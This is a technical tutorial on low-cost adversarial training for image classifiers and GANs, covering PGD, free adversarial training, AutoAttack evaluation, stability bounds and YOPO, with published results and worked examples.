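# Low-Cost Adversarial Training: Reusing Perturbations, Robustness Trade-offs and Faster GAN Training

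## What adversarial training does and why it is expensive

Adversarial training is a method of training a neural network so that small, deliberately chosen changes to an input do not change the network's prediction. Researchers developed it mainly for image classifiers, and it is one of the few defences against such changes that have held up under strong attacks. It is slow because each training step includes a search for the most harmful change to each image, which usually takes several times as much computation as the rest of the step. Since 2019, several methods have made it faster by reusing computation. The best known is free adversarial training, which uses one gradient calculation for both the change to the image and the update to the network. Researchers later used the same technique to speed up the training of generative adversarial networks, which generate images rather than classify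 them.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that has been deliberately altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) give the standard example in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. An image classifier labelled a photograph a panda, but labelled it a gibbon after they added a pattern too faint to see. The pattern changed each pixel value by at most 0.007, roughly the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record.

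Their explanation starts from a simple model, a weighted sum $w^\top x$ of $n$ inputs whose weights have average magnitude $m$. Shifting every input by a tiny amount $\epsilon$, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, increases the sum by $\epsilon m n$. This increase grows with the number of inputs, so it can be large for a photograph, which has many pixels, even though each pixel changes by only $\epsilon$. They argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

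The direction of the change matters far more than its size. Random noise of the same size pushes some inputs the right way and others the wrong way, so its effects cancel out on average. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. An ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of their adversarial digits. Networks trained on two kinds of random noise did about as badly, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%, while training on adversarial examples reduced the error to 17.9%.

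### The min-max problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the defence the form that most later work uses:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its correct label, and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over such pairs from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$. The network's weights are $\theta$. The loss $L$ rises as the network's answer gets worse. The perturbation $\delta$ is the change to the image, $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any pixel value, and the perturbation radius $\epsilon$ is the limit on that change.

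The inner maximisation is an attack that holds the weights fixed and searches for the perturbation that increases the loss most. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the attacked images. If the inner maximum is small enough for some image, then no allowed perturbation can fool the network on it, which is a much stronger guarantee than surviving one particular attack. Nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a large network with a practical amount of computation, so practical methods approximate it.

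The cheapest approximation is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from the same paper as the panda:

$$\delta = \epsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each pixel, the direction in which a small change would raise the loss. FGSM moves every pixel the full distance $\epsilon$ in that direction. If the loss were linear in the image, this step would reach the exact maximum. For a deep network it is a rough guess, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that FGSM was designed to be fast rather than optimal.

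Projected gradient descent with $K$ steps (PGD-K) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. It starts from a random perturbation $\delta_0$ within the radius and repeats, for $t = 0,\dots,K-1$:

$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\Big(\delta_t + \alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,\,x+\delta_t,\,y)\big)\Big)$$

The step size is $\alpha$, and $\Pi_\epsilon$ clips every entry back into the range from $-\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 with a radius of 8, where pixel values run from 0 to 255. Seven such steps could change a pixel value by as much as 14, so the clipping is needed to keep the change within 8.

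To test whether PGD gets close to the true maximum loss, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of five test images. The runs ended at many different points, but the final losses for each image clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this, the researchers conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The experiment doesn't rule out isolated perturbations with higher loss that gradient methods miss.

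Once the attack has produced $\delta$, the outer step is an ordinary weight update with $x+\delta$ as the training image. By Danskin's theorem, the gradient at an exact inner maximum is a descent direction for the whole problem. The theorem's conditions do not strictly hold here, because the networks are not differentiable everywhere and the maxima are approximate, but the loss on attacked images still fell steadily in the experiments.

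### Counting the cost

A convenient way to measure training compute is to count passes. A pass is one forward and backward run of the network on a minibatch, the small batch of images that training processes at a time. Ordinary training takes one pass per minibatch. PGD-K training takes about $K+1$, with $K$ passes to build the perturbation and one to update the weights. The attack steps must run one after another because each gradient depends on where the last step ended.

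In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) timed adversarial training on one network design, a Wide-ResNet 32-10. CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but harder, with 100 classes.

| Training | Passes per minibatch | CIFAR-10, minutes | CIFAR-100, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 780 | 811 |
| PGD-2 | 3 | – | 2,053 |
| PGD-7 | 8 | 5,418 | 5,157 |

On CIFAR-10 that is 13 hours against nearly four days, a ratio of 6.9 rather than the 8 that the count predicts. The CIFAR-100 results suggest why. Their three training times lie on a straight line of 811 minutes plus about 621 for every attack step. An attack step therefore took roughly three quarters as long as an ordinary training step, plausibly because it loads no new images and updates no weights. So $K+1$ somewhat overstates the training time, but the time still rises linearly with $K$.

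On large datasets, adversarial training requires more computation than most groups have. For ImageNet, a collection of over a million higher-resolution photographs, Shafahi and colleagues cite a classifier trained with a 30-step attack on 128 GPUs, using 31 times the computation of ordinary training. Newer hardware has shortened training times, but adversarial training still takes a multiple of the computation of ordinary training. In *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026), training a smaller network on CIFAR-10 took 6,954 seconds with PGD and 1,996 seconds with FGSM.

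FGSM training is the obvious way to save computation, since it needs only two passes, but its plain form is unreliable. Mądry and colleagues found that at large radii the network overfits to the narrow set of perturbations that FGSM produces and shows no robustness to PGD.

### Measuring what the money buys

Clean accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly without an attack. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under a stated attack with a stated radius. In Shafahi and colleagues' comparison, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 95.01% and a robust accuracy of 0.00% under PGD-20. The network trained with PGD-7 had 87.25% and 45.84%. Adversarial training thus also causes more mistakes on ordinary images, and better methods have reduced this loss of accuracy but not eliminated it. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 robust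 CIFAR-10 models from a public leaderboard with the best ordinary classifiers. The most robust model reached 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy, and its clean accuracy was still 5.9 points below that of the best ordinary model.

Robust accuracy measured under a stated attack is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, which is the share of images for which no perturbation within the radius causes a misclassification. If the attack fails to find such a perturbation, the image counts as robust, even though a better attack might succeed. The weaker the attack, the looser the bound. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20.

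Sometimes the gap is much larger than ten points, because a defence can spoil the gradients the attack relies on without removing the adversarial examples. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven depended on this effect. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, demonstrated one way it happens. If a network puts almost all its probability on the right class, the gradient of the usual loss rounds to zero in computer arithmetic, and PGD has no direction to follow. Dividing the network's raw outputs by a constant restores the gradient without changing any of the network's decisions, and the apparent robustness collapses.

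Their remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning for each new defence. Two are versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically, one using the usual loss and the other a loss that does not change when the model's outputs are rescaled. The third searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein tested 49 published models that had no random components. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers reported for all but one, and more than ten points lower for 13. One model scored 89.48% against the first PGD variant and 0.00% against the full set. AutoAttack is a collection of particular attacks, so the robust accuracy it measures is also an upper bound. Its designers proposed it as a minimum test, but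 it has become the standard one.

### Generative adversarial networks

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a pair of networks that train against each other. The generator $G$ turns random noise $z$ into an image $G(z)$. The discriminator $D$ takes an image and outputs its estimate of the probability that the image is real. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, wrote the contest as

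$$\min_G \max_D\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))]$$

where $p_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution of real images and $p_z$ that of the noise. The first term is high when the discriminator accepts real images, the second when it rejects generated ones. The discriminator's weights move to raise the total, the generator's to lower it.

Training alternates between the discriminator and the generator. Each round takes one or more gradient steps on the discriminator, using a minibatch of real images and one of noise, then a step on the generator, using fresh noise. Goodfellow and colleagues used one discriminator step per round, which requires the least computation. They also recommended that the generator maximise $\log D(G(z))$ instead of minimising $\log(1-D(G(z)))$. Early in training, the discriminator rejects the crude fakes with near certainty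 and the original objective goes flat, so the new one gives the generator a stronger gradient.

In theory, with unlimited capacity and a discriminator that reaches its optimum in every round, the generated images come to follow the same distribution as the real ones, and the discriminator can do no better than output one half for every image. Real GANs do not meet those conditions. The proof works with distributions directly, while training adjusts the weights of two deep networks. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) states that the theoretical result depends on convexity and does not apply to this kind of training. Each network's update changes the problem that the other is solving, and gradient descent may fail to converge.

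GAN training commonly fails through mode collapse, in which the generator produces the same few images whatever noise it receives. *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (2016) describes the extreme case, in which the generator always outputs the same point. The 2014 paper had already described how collapse can happen if the generator trains too long without an update to the discriminator.

GANs have no equivalent of test accuracy, so researchers score samples with a separate image classifier, Inception. The Inception Score (IS), which also comes from *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, is

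$$\mathrm{IS} = \exp\big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathrm{KL}(p(y\mid x)\,\|\,p(y))\big)$$

Here $x$ is a generated image, $p(y\mid x)$ is the classifier's spread of probability over labels for that image, $p(y)$ is the average of those spreads over all generated images, and KL is a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. The score is high when the classifier is sure about each image and the images cover many classes. It never looks at a real image. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced as a more consistent measure, does. It takes the activations of a late layer of Inception for real and generated images, summarises each set by its mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and computes

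$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

with $r$ for real and $g$ for generated. A higher IS is better, and a lower FID.

One more quantity links GANs to adversarial examples. The local Lipschitz constant of a network $f$ at an input $x$ is the fastest rate at which its output can change as the input moves a little:

$$\mathrm{Lip}_r(f,x) = \max_{0<\|\delta\|\le r} \frac{|f(x+\delta)-f(x)|}{\|\delta\|}$$

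For a smooth network and a very small $r$, the local Lipschitz constant is the size of the gradient at $x$. For the weighted sum in the panda argument, with $\delta$ measured by its largest entry, it is $mn$, which is why a shift of $\epsilon$ could move the output by $\epsilon m n$. A network with a small local Lipschitz constant around an image is hard to fool there. The discriminator's constant also matters in a GAN because the generator learns only through the discriminator's gradient with respect to the image, and that gradient is less useful for training if the discriminator's output changes sharply between nearly identical images.

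### One word, two opponents

GAN training and adversarial training are both min-max problems, but the opponents differ. In a GAN, the opponent is the generator, a network whose weights persist through training and which is usually kept at the end. In adversarial training, the opponent is a perturbation that changes each input pixel by at most $\epsilon$, which standard PGD training builds from scratch for each minibatch and then discards. The two methods can be combined because a GAN's discriminator is a classifier with two classes, real and generated, so it can be trained on adversarially perturbed inputs like any other classifier.

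Methods that reduce the computation needed for adversarial training have two aims. One is to train a robust classifier, judged by its robust accuracy for a given amount of computation, preferably under AutoAttack. The other is to train a GAN to a given image quality in less time. The GAN's discriminator does not need to withstand an attacker, so the perturbations are useful only if they make the generator train faster.

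## Training on one shared gradient: free adversarial training

PGD training runs many passes per minibatch and uses only part of what each one produces. A pass ends with backpropagation, which works back from the loss to the input one layer at a time. In the first layer, the weights $W$ turn the perturbed image into $a = W(x+\delta)$. By the time backpropagation gets there it has already found $\partial L/\partial a$, and two short multiplications then give two gradients:

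$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial a}\,(x+\delta)^\top \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \delta} = W^\top\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}$$

The weight update uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and the attack uses the gradient with respect to the input. PGD-K training uses only the input gradient in its $K$ attack passes and only the weight gradient in its final pass. Free adversarial training, the method of Shafahi and colleagues, uses both gradients in every pass.

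Before free adversarial training, *Universal Adversarial Training* (2018) trained networks against a universal perturbation, a single pattern added to every image. It updated the pattern and the weights from the same backward pass, which halved the training time compared with two separate passes and reduced robustness only slightly. Free adversarial training applies the same update to a separate perturbation for each image in the minibatch.

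### The algorithm

Let $T$ be the number of epochs (passes through the training set) that ordinary training would take, $m$ the replay count and $\tau$ the learning rate.

```
1  δ ← 0
2  for T/m epochs:
3      for each minibatch (x, y):
4          repeat m times:
5              run one pass on (x + δ, y); keep g_θ = ∇_θ L and g_δ = ∇_δ L
6              θ ← θ − τ · g_θ
7              δ ← δ + ε · sign(g_δ)
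8              clip every entry of δ to [−ε, ε]
```

Line 1 is outside every loop, so it sets the perturbation to zero only once. In the ImageNet code that Shafahi and colleagues released, $\delta$ is a single array the size of a minibatch, so the image in position 17 of a minibatch starts with the perturbation computed for the image in position 17 of the previous minibatch.

Training makes $m$ passes in a row over each minibatch (line 4), so the number of epochs is divided by $m$ to compensate (line 2). With $m=4$, the released code shortens a 90-epoch schedule to 23 epochs, rounding up, and cuts the learning rate every 8 epochs instead of every 30.

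In lines 5 to 8, both gradients come from the same weights and the same perturbed images, so lines 6 and 7 can run in either order. The attack step in line 7 has the full length $\epsilon$, as in FGSM. Because $\delta$ starts at zero and moves in steps of $\epsilon$, each of its entries is always $-\epsilon$, 0 or $\epsilon$.

Over the whole of training, each image gets $m \times T/m = T$ passes, whereas PGD-K would use $T(K+1)$. Both the number of passes and the number of weight updates are the same as in ordinary training, but the images are less varied. The ImageNet code crops and flips each photograph at random when it loads a minibatch, and all four replays use the same crop and flip, so the network trains on 23 versions of each photograph instead of 90.

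### Two replays by hand

A logistic classifier with two inputs is small enough to follow on paper. It computes a score $s = w^\top(x+\delta)$ and, for an image with label $+1$, has the loss $L = \log(1+e^{-s})$. Writing $\sigma(-s) = 1/(1+e^{s})$, the two gradients are

$$\nabla_w L = -\sigma(-s)\,(x+\delta) \qquad\qquad \nabla_\delta L = -\sigma(-s)\,w$$

The factor $\sigma(-s)$ appears in both, which is the shared work in miniature. Take $w=(1,-0.5)$, $x=(0.6,0.2)$, $\epsilon=0.1$, a learning rate of 0.5 and $\delta=(0,0)$.

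| | Replay 1 | Replay 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights $w$ at the start | (1, −0.5) | (1.113, −0.462) |
| Training input $x+\delta$ | (0.6, 0.2) | (0.5, 0.3) |
| Score $s$ | 0.500 | 0.418 |
| Loss | 0.474 | 0.506 |
| $\nabla_w L$ | (−0.227, −0.076) | (−0.199, −0.119) |
| $\nabla_\delta L$ | (−0.378, 0.189) | (−0.442, 0.184) |
| New weights | (1.113, −0.462) | (1.213, −0.403) |
| New $\delta$ | (−0.1, 0.1) | (−0.1, 0.1) |

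The first replay trains on the clean input, because $\delta$ is still zero. The second trains on an input perturbed using the gradient at the old weights $(1,-0.5)$, although the weights have since moved to $(1.113,-0.462)$. At the end of the second replay, the step in line 7 would take $\delta$ to $(-0.2, 0.2)$, but clipping brings it back to $(-0.1, 0.1)$. This perturbation also uses the gradient at the weights from before the latest update.

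The delay does no harm here because the worst perturbation for a linear classifier depends only on the signs of the weights, and neither sign changed. But if the second weight had started at $-0.03$, the first update would have raised it to about $+0.006$, and adding 0.1 to the second input would then have made the image slightly easier to classify.

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, describe this as a stale gradient problem. Each weight update is also affected, because it uses a gradient computed for a perturbation that the same pass has just replaced. They expect the problem to be worse when the steps are large. Their own method, for language models, holds the weights fixed for $K$ passes while it builds up the perturbation and sums the weight gradients, then updates the weights once. This removes the staleness but loses the saving, because each weight update again takes $K$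 passes. They wanted better accuracy on ordinary text, not robustness, and they raised BERT-base's average score on the GLUE language benchmark from 78.3 to 79.4. In their comparison, free adversarial training failed to converge in one of five runs on one task, though PGD training also had one such failure on a different task.

### The original results

Shafahi and colleagues trained a Wide-ResNet 32-10 on both CIFAR datasets with a radius of 8 and attacked it with PGD-20.

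| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free, $m=2$ | 91.45% | 33.92% | 69.20% | 15.37% |
| Free, $m=4$ | 87.83% | 41.15% | 65.28% | 20.64% |
| Free, $m=8$ | 85.96% | 46.82% | 62.13% | 25.88% |
| Free, $m=10$ | 83.94% | 46.31% | 59.27% | 25.15% |
| PGD-7 | 87.25% | 45.84% | 59.87% | 22.76% |

On CIFAR-10, the $m=8$ network took 785 minutes to train, almost exactly as long as ordinary training, while the PGD-7 network took 5,418 minutes. Free adversarial training therefore took about a seventh as long as PGD-7, with robust accuracy about one percentage point higher and clean accuracy about one point lower. On CIFAR-100, it beat PGD-7 on both measures and took about 13 hours instead of nearly 86.

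The ImageNet result was the more striking one in 2019 because earlier work had used 128 GPUs. Shafahi and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard network design, in two days on four GPUs, and it kept about 40% accuracy under PGD. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) reran the released code with $m=4$ on four newer GPUs, which took 52 hours. At a radius of 2, they measured 64.37% clean accuracy and 43.28% accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack with ten restarts. At a radius of 4, the figures were 60.42% and 31.08%.

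All the 2019 numbers predate AutoAttack, so they are looser upper bounds on robust accuracy than a current paper would report. But restarting PGD-20 ten times lowered the $m=8$ CIFAR-10 network's accuracy only from 46.82% to 46.33%, which suggests that its robustness does not depend on where the attack starts.

### Choosing the replay count

In the table, robust accuracy rises steeply up to $m=8$ and then dips, while clean accuracy falls throughout. Robust accuracy rises because more of the weight updates use a perturbation that has been updated with the image's own gradient. The first replay of a minibatch uses a perturbation left over from other images, and only the later replays use one updated for the current image. The share of weight updates that use such a perturbation is therefore zero with $m=1$, half with $m=2$ and seven eighths with $m=8$.

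The fall in accuracy comes from training for fewer epochs. At $m=8$, a CIFAR-10 schedule of 205 ordinary epochs shrinks to about 26. In each epoch, the network makes eight consecutive updates on the same minibatch, which pull it towards those images, and then doesn't see them again until the next epoch. To separate this effect from the attack, Shafahi and colleagues also replayed minibatches without perturbation. A few replays barely changed clean accuracy, but many reduced it drastically.

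The best replay count $m$ depends on the dataset. Cheng, Fu and Farnia (2024), in *Stability and Generalization in Free Adversarial Training*, trained the smaller ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with replay counts of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and measured robust accuracies of 28.2%, 46.3%, 47.2%, 48.2% and 46.9%. Robust accuracy was also highest at 8 on CIFAR-100, but at 6 on SVHN (photographed house numbers) and at 10, the largest value they tried, on Tiny-ImageNet (a cut-down ImageNet). For the full ImageNet, Wong and colleagues describe $m=4$ as the best-performing version.

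A reasonable starting point is therefore $m = 8$ for CIFAR-sized problems and $m = 4$ for ImageNet, followed by a small sweep scored with a multi-step attack on held-out images. The sweep is mainly useful for avoiding values that are too low. On CIFAR-10, Cheng and colleagues lost 20 points going from 8 down to 2, but only 1.3 going from 8 up to 10. Someone with compute to spare can raise $m$ without cutting the number of epochs, which preserves the variety but increases the compute needed in proportion to $m$.

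### How free is it?

Free adversarial training takes about as long as ordinary training with the same number of epochs, which justifies the name, but it takes longer than ordinary training done efficiently. By 2020, lower-precision arithmetic and a cyclic learning rate, which rises from zero to a peak and falls back again, had cut ordinary CIFAR-10 training to minutes. Wong and colleagues applied both techniques to adversarial training and looked for the shortest schedule that reached 45% robust accuracy.

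| Training | Epochs | Seconds per epoch | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-7, original code | 205 | 1,456 | 4,966 |
| Free, $m=8$, original code | 205 | 198 | 674 |
| PGD-7, fast schedule | 10 | 105 | 17.49 |
| Free, $m=8$, fast schedule | 80 | 13 | 17.44 |

The table counts each replay in free adversarial training as an epoch, so 80 epochs are 10 trips through the data. PGD-7 needed 10 epochs with 8 passes per image, and free adversarial training needed 80 epochs with one. Both therefore used 80 passes per image, and the sevenfold advantage disappears. Free adversarial training made eight times as many weight updates with those passes but did no better. Most of its advantage in 2019 thus came from comparing it with a PGD schedule that was far longer than necessary.

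With longer fast schedules in the same study, free adversarial training reached 46.18% robust and 78.38% clean accuracy in 21 minutes, while PGD-7 reached 50.69% and 82.46% in 69 minutes. Free adversarial training was faster but worse on both measures, so the 2019 result that it matched PGD-7 does not hold in this setting.

Free adversarial training generally does poorly on short schedules. On ImageNet at a radius of 4, Wong and colleagues found that its robust accuracy with $m=3$ fell from 31.08% with the original 92 epochs to 22.18% with a fast 15-epoch schedule. Doubling the 15 epochs raised it to 27.08%. They did not tune the schedule for free adversarial training and warn against concluding that the two are incompatible. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) reports a similar pattern on CIFAR-10, where free adversarial training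 was given 96 epochs to get results comparable to those other methods reached in 30. One of those methods was PGD-2, whose 30 epochs take 90 passes per image, so the total computation was again about the same. The paper also reports that free adversarial training with $m=8$ can suffer catastrophic overfitting, a sudden loss of robustness to multi-step attacks, although at larger radii than plain FGSM training.

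The method now has many alternatives, and Pan and Yao's benchmark covers more than twenty fast methods. Researchers still use free adversarial training, however. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) trained its robust models with it, and *SORA* (2026) ran it as a baseline with $m=8$ and 10 trips through the data, which gives the same 80 passes.

### Carrying the perturbation over

The algorithm's oddest feature is that it starts the attack on one set of images from a perturbation built for another, unrelated set. Starting from an earlier perturbation is called a warm start. *SORA* links this choice to universal perturbations, which are single patterns that can fool a network on many different images. A perturbation left over from one set might therefore already make the network less accurate on the next.

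Continuing the worked example shows how inheriting a perturbation can go wrong. The two replays ended with $w=(1.213,-0.403)$ and $\delta=(-0.1,0.1)$. Suppose the next image is $(0.3,0.5)$ with label $-1$. The inherited perturbation lowers the score, which is the correct direction for this label, so the first replay trains on an image that is easier than the original, with a loss of 0.69 instead of 0.78. Its gradient then moves $\delta$ by $(0.1,-0.1)$ to $(0,0)$, so the second replay trains on the clean image. The perturbation becomes harmful only in the third replay, so with $m=2$ the classifier would never train on a harmful perturbation of this image.

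An image with thousands of pixels is a less extreme case. If the inherited signs are unrelated to the new image, about half of them will be right by chance. The wrong half need two steps of size $\epsilon$, one to reach zero and another to reach the correct side, provided the gradient keeps its signs between steps. Starting from zero would take only one step. This may partly explain why $m=2$ does so badly.

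Andriushchenko and Flammarion also raise an objection in principle. They point out that the maximum in the min-max problem is inside the average over images, so each image needs its own search for its worst perturbation. Alternating steps on the weights and on one persistent perturbation would instead suit the problem in *Universal Adversarial Training*, where a single $\delta$ has to work for all the images at once.

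Wong and colleagues saw little reason to expect one minibatch's perturbation to be a good starting point for the next, and suspected that any non-zero start would work. In their tests with FGSM training, starting from zero gave 0.00% robust accuracy, starting from the previous minibatch's perturbation gave 42.37%, and starting from random noise gave 44.01%. Cheng and colleagues' version of free adversarial training draws fresh random noise for every minibatch and still reached 48.2% on CIFAR-10. Neither result comes from comparing otherwise identical free training with and without the reused perturbation, which would settle whether reuse helps. But neither gives evidence that it does, and drawing random noise takes almost no compute.

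### Why simultaneous updates might generalise better

Free adversarial training sometimes does better than PGD training on test images, even though it solves the inner problem more crudely. This may be because it overfits less. Networks trained against PGD for a long time learn to resist attacks on nearly all their training images but on fewer than half of the test images. *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training* (Xiao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) studies this robust overfitting in terms of stability.

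A training method is $\gamma$-uniformly stable if changing a single training image changes the expected loss under the worst perturbation by at most $\gamma$ on any test image. By a standard theorem, the expected gap between the training and test values of that loss is then at most $\gamma$. *Train simultaneously, generalize better* (2020) used stability to analyse min-max training in general, and its bounds suggest that solving the inner problem fully before each outer step can widen the gap. Cheng and colleagues extended this analysis to free adversarial training.

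They make no assumption of convexity, but they need several others:

- The loss lies between 0 and 1. Its rate of change is at most $L$ overall and at most $L_w$ with respect to the weights, and its gradient changes at a rate of at most $\beta$.
- The perturbation lies in a ball of radius $\epsilon$, with size measured by Euclidean length instead of by the largest pixel change.
- The learning rate shrinks over time, as $c/t$ for standard adversarial training and $c/(mt)$ for the free version, where $c$ is a constant.
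- For free adversarial training, the gradient with respect to the image never has a length below $1/\psi$.

With $n$ training images, minibatches of size $b$, $T$ weight updates in total (not epochs, as above) and an attack step of length $\alpha_\delta\epsilon$, the bound for free adversarial training is

$$\text{gap} \le \frac{b}{n}\Big(1+\frac{1}{\lambda}\Big)\Big(\frac{2LL_w\lambda}{b\beta}\Big)^{\frac{1}{\lambda+1}}\Big(\frac{T}{m}\Big)^{\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+1}}, \qquad \lambda = \beta c\Big(1+\frac{\beta c}{m}+\alpha_\delta\epsilon\psi\beta\Big)^{m-1}$$

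The bound for free adversarial training scales as $T^{\lambda/(\lambda+1)}/n$, and the bound for standard adversarial training scales as $(T/n)^{\lambda'/(\lambda'+1)}$, with $\lambda'=\beta c$. If the number of epochs is fixed, $T$ grows in proportion to $n$, so the standard bound stays constant as $n$ increases, while the free bound falls towards zero.

The difference comes from one step in the proofs. For standard training, Cheng and colleagues assume an attack that finds the exact worst perturbation. Two almost identical networks could have worst perturbations on opposite sides of the ball, $2\epsilon$ apart, so the proof has to allow for that distance at every update. In free adversarial training, the two networks' perturbations start from the same random point and move by gradient steps, so they separate only gradually.

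That argument depends little on updating the weights and the perturbation at the same time. Cheng and colleagues derive the same rate for one-step training with a random start, which finishes the perturbation before it updates the weights. Repeating their one-step argument $K$ times gives the same rate for PGD-K with a random start, with $\lambda = \beta c(1+\alpha_\delta\epsilon\psi\beta)^K$. The theory therefore distinguishes attacks made of gradient steps from a perfect attack, which nobody can run, but it doesn't distinguish free adversarial training from the PGD training it competes with.

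The constants are also very large. Cheng and colleagues checked the assumption about the gradient on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and found a minimum length of around $10^{-3}$, which makes $\psi$ about 1,000. With a radius of 0.5, a full-length step ($\alpha_\delta=1$), $\beta=1$ and $m=4$, the bracket in $\lambda$ is about 500 and its cube is over 100 million. Unless $c$ is very small, the bound is close to $bT/(mn)$, the number of epochs that training runs. Their experiments run 50 epochs, so the bound is about 50 for a loss that cannot exceed 1. Cheng and colleagues note that their conclusions compare upper bounds, not the gaps themselves.

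The experiments are better evidence. Cheng and colleagues trained ResNet-18 with PGD-10 for 200 epochs and with free adversarial training for $200/m$ epochs, at a perturbation radius of 8/255, and measured accuracy under PGD.

| | Training images | Test images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD-10 | 95.1% | 43.7% | 51.4 |
| CIFAR-10, free, $m=8$ | 55.6% | 48.2% | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-100, PGD-10 | 96.0% | 20.3% | 75.7 |
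| CIFAR-100, free, $m=8$ | 36.7% | 24.9% | 11.8 |

The gap also shrank faster for free adversarial training as the training set grew from 10,000 to 50,000 images, as the theory predicts. The networks were more robust than PGD-trained ones to Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, so gradient masking is unlikely to explain their robustness. Simultaneous updates had a similar effect on TRADES, a method that penalises differences between a network's outputs on clean and perturbed images. On CIFAR-10 they cut its gap from 35.3 to 11.4 points, while test accuracy barely changed, from 50.4% to 49.8%.

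The gap is small mostly because training accuracy is low, and a network can have a small gap because it has learned less. The comparison also depends heavily on when training stops. At the 50th of 200 epochs, PGD-10 had a robust test accuracy of 47.1% and a gap of only 6.6 points. Free adversarial training with $m=4$, a quarter of the way through its schedule, had 35.4% and a gap of 1.6. PGD-10's robust test accuracy then fell over the next 150 epochs, so much of free adversarial training's final lead comes from robust overfitting in PGD-10 that early stopping would have prevented. Free adversarial training still needed less computation in this experiment. With $m=8$, it reached 48.2% using 200 passes per image, while PGD-10 had used 550 by its 50th epoch.

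## Reusing work across layers, epochs and images

Free adversarial training uses both the weight and input gradients from every pass, but it still runs the whole network for each perturbation update and does not keep an image's perturbation for the next epoch. Other methods reuse more by holding the deeper layers' gradient fixed while updating the perturbation several times through the first layer, keeping each image's perturbation from one epoch to the next, or sharing one perturbation among many images. These methods save passes by using gradients or perturbations that are slightly out of date or less specific to the image.

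### Across layers: YOPO

A perturbation enters the network only through the first layer. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *You Only Propagate Once*, used this to make most attack steps cheap. Write $f_0$ for the first layer and $a = f_0(x+\delta)$ for its output. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_\delta L = J_0(x+\delta)^\top p, \qquad p = \frac{\partial L}{\partial a}$$

where $J_0$ is the matrix of the first layer's derivatives. Computing $p$ takes a full pass, while multiplying it by $J_0^\top$ involves only the first layer. PGD recomputes both at every step. The method, YOPO, computes $p$ once and then takes several steps with it.

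YOPO-$m$-$n$ handles a minibatch as follows:

1. Run a full pass at the current perturbation and store $p$.
2. Repeat $n$ times: recompute the first layer's derivative, move $\delta$ along $J_0^\top p$, and clip.
3. Do steps 1 and 2 $m$ times in all. The full passes also supply weight gradients, which the method adds up and applies in one update at the end.

YOPO-$m$-$n$ requires about $m$ full passes plus $mn$ first-layer steps. YOPO-5-3 thus makes 15 attack steps with roughly five full passes, while PGD-10 makes ten attack steps with 11. Storing $p$ takes only 67 MB extra for 256 CIFAR-10 images and a first layer with 64 channels.

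With $n=1$, YOPO is almost the same as free adversarial training, except that YOPO updates the weights at the end of each minibatch instead of after every pass. Zhang and colleagues delay the update because of momentum, the running average of past gradients that most training adds to each update. They warn that accumulating it over several perturbed copies of the same minibatch makes overfitting a serious problem.

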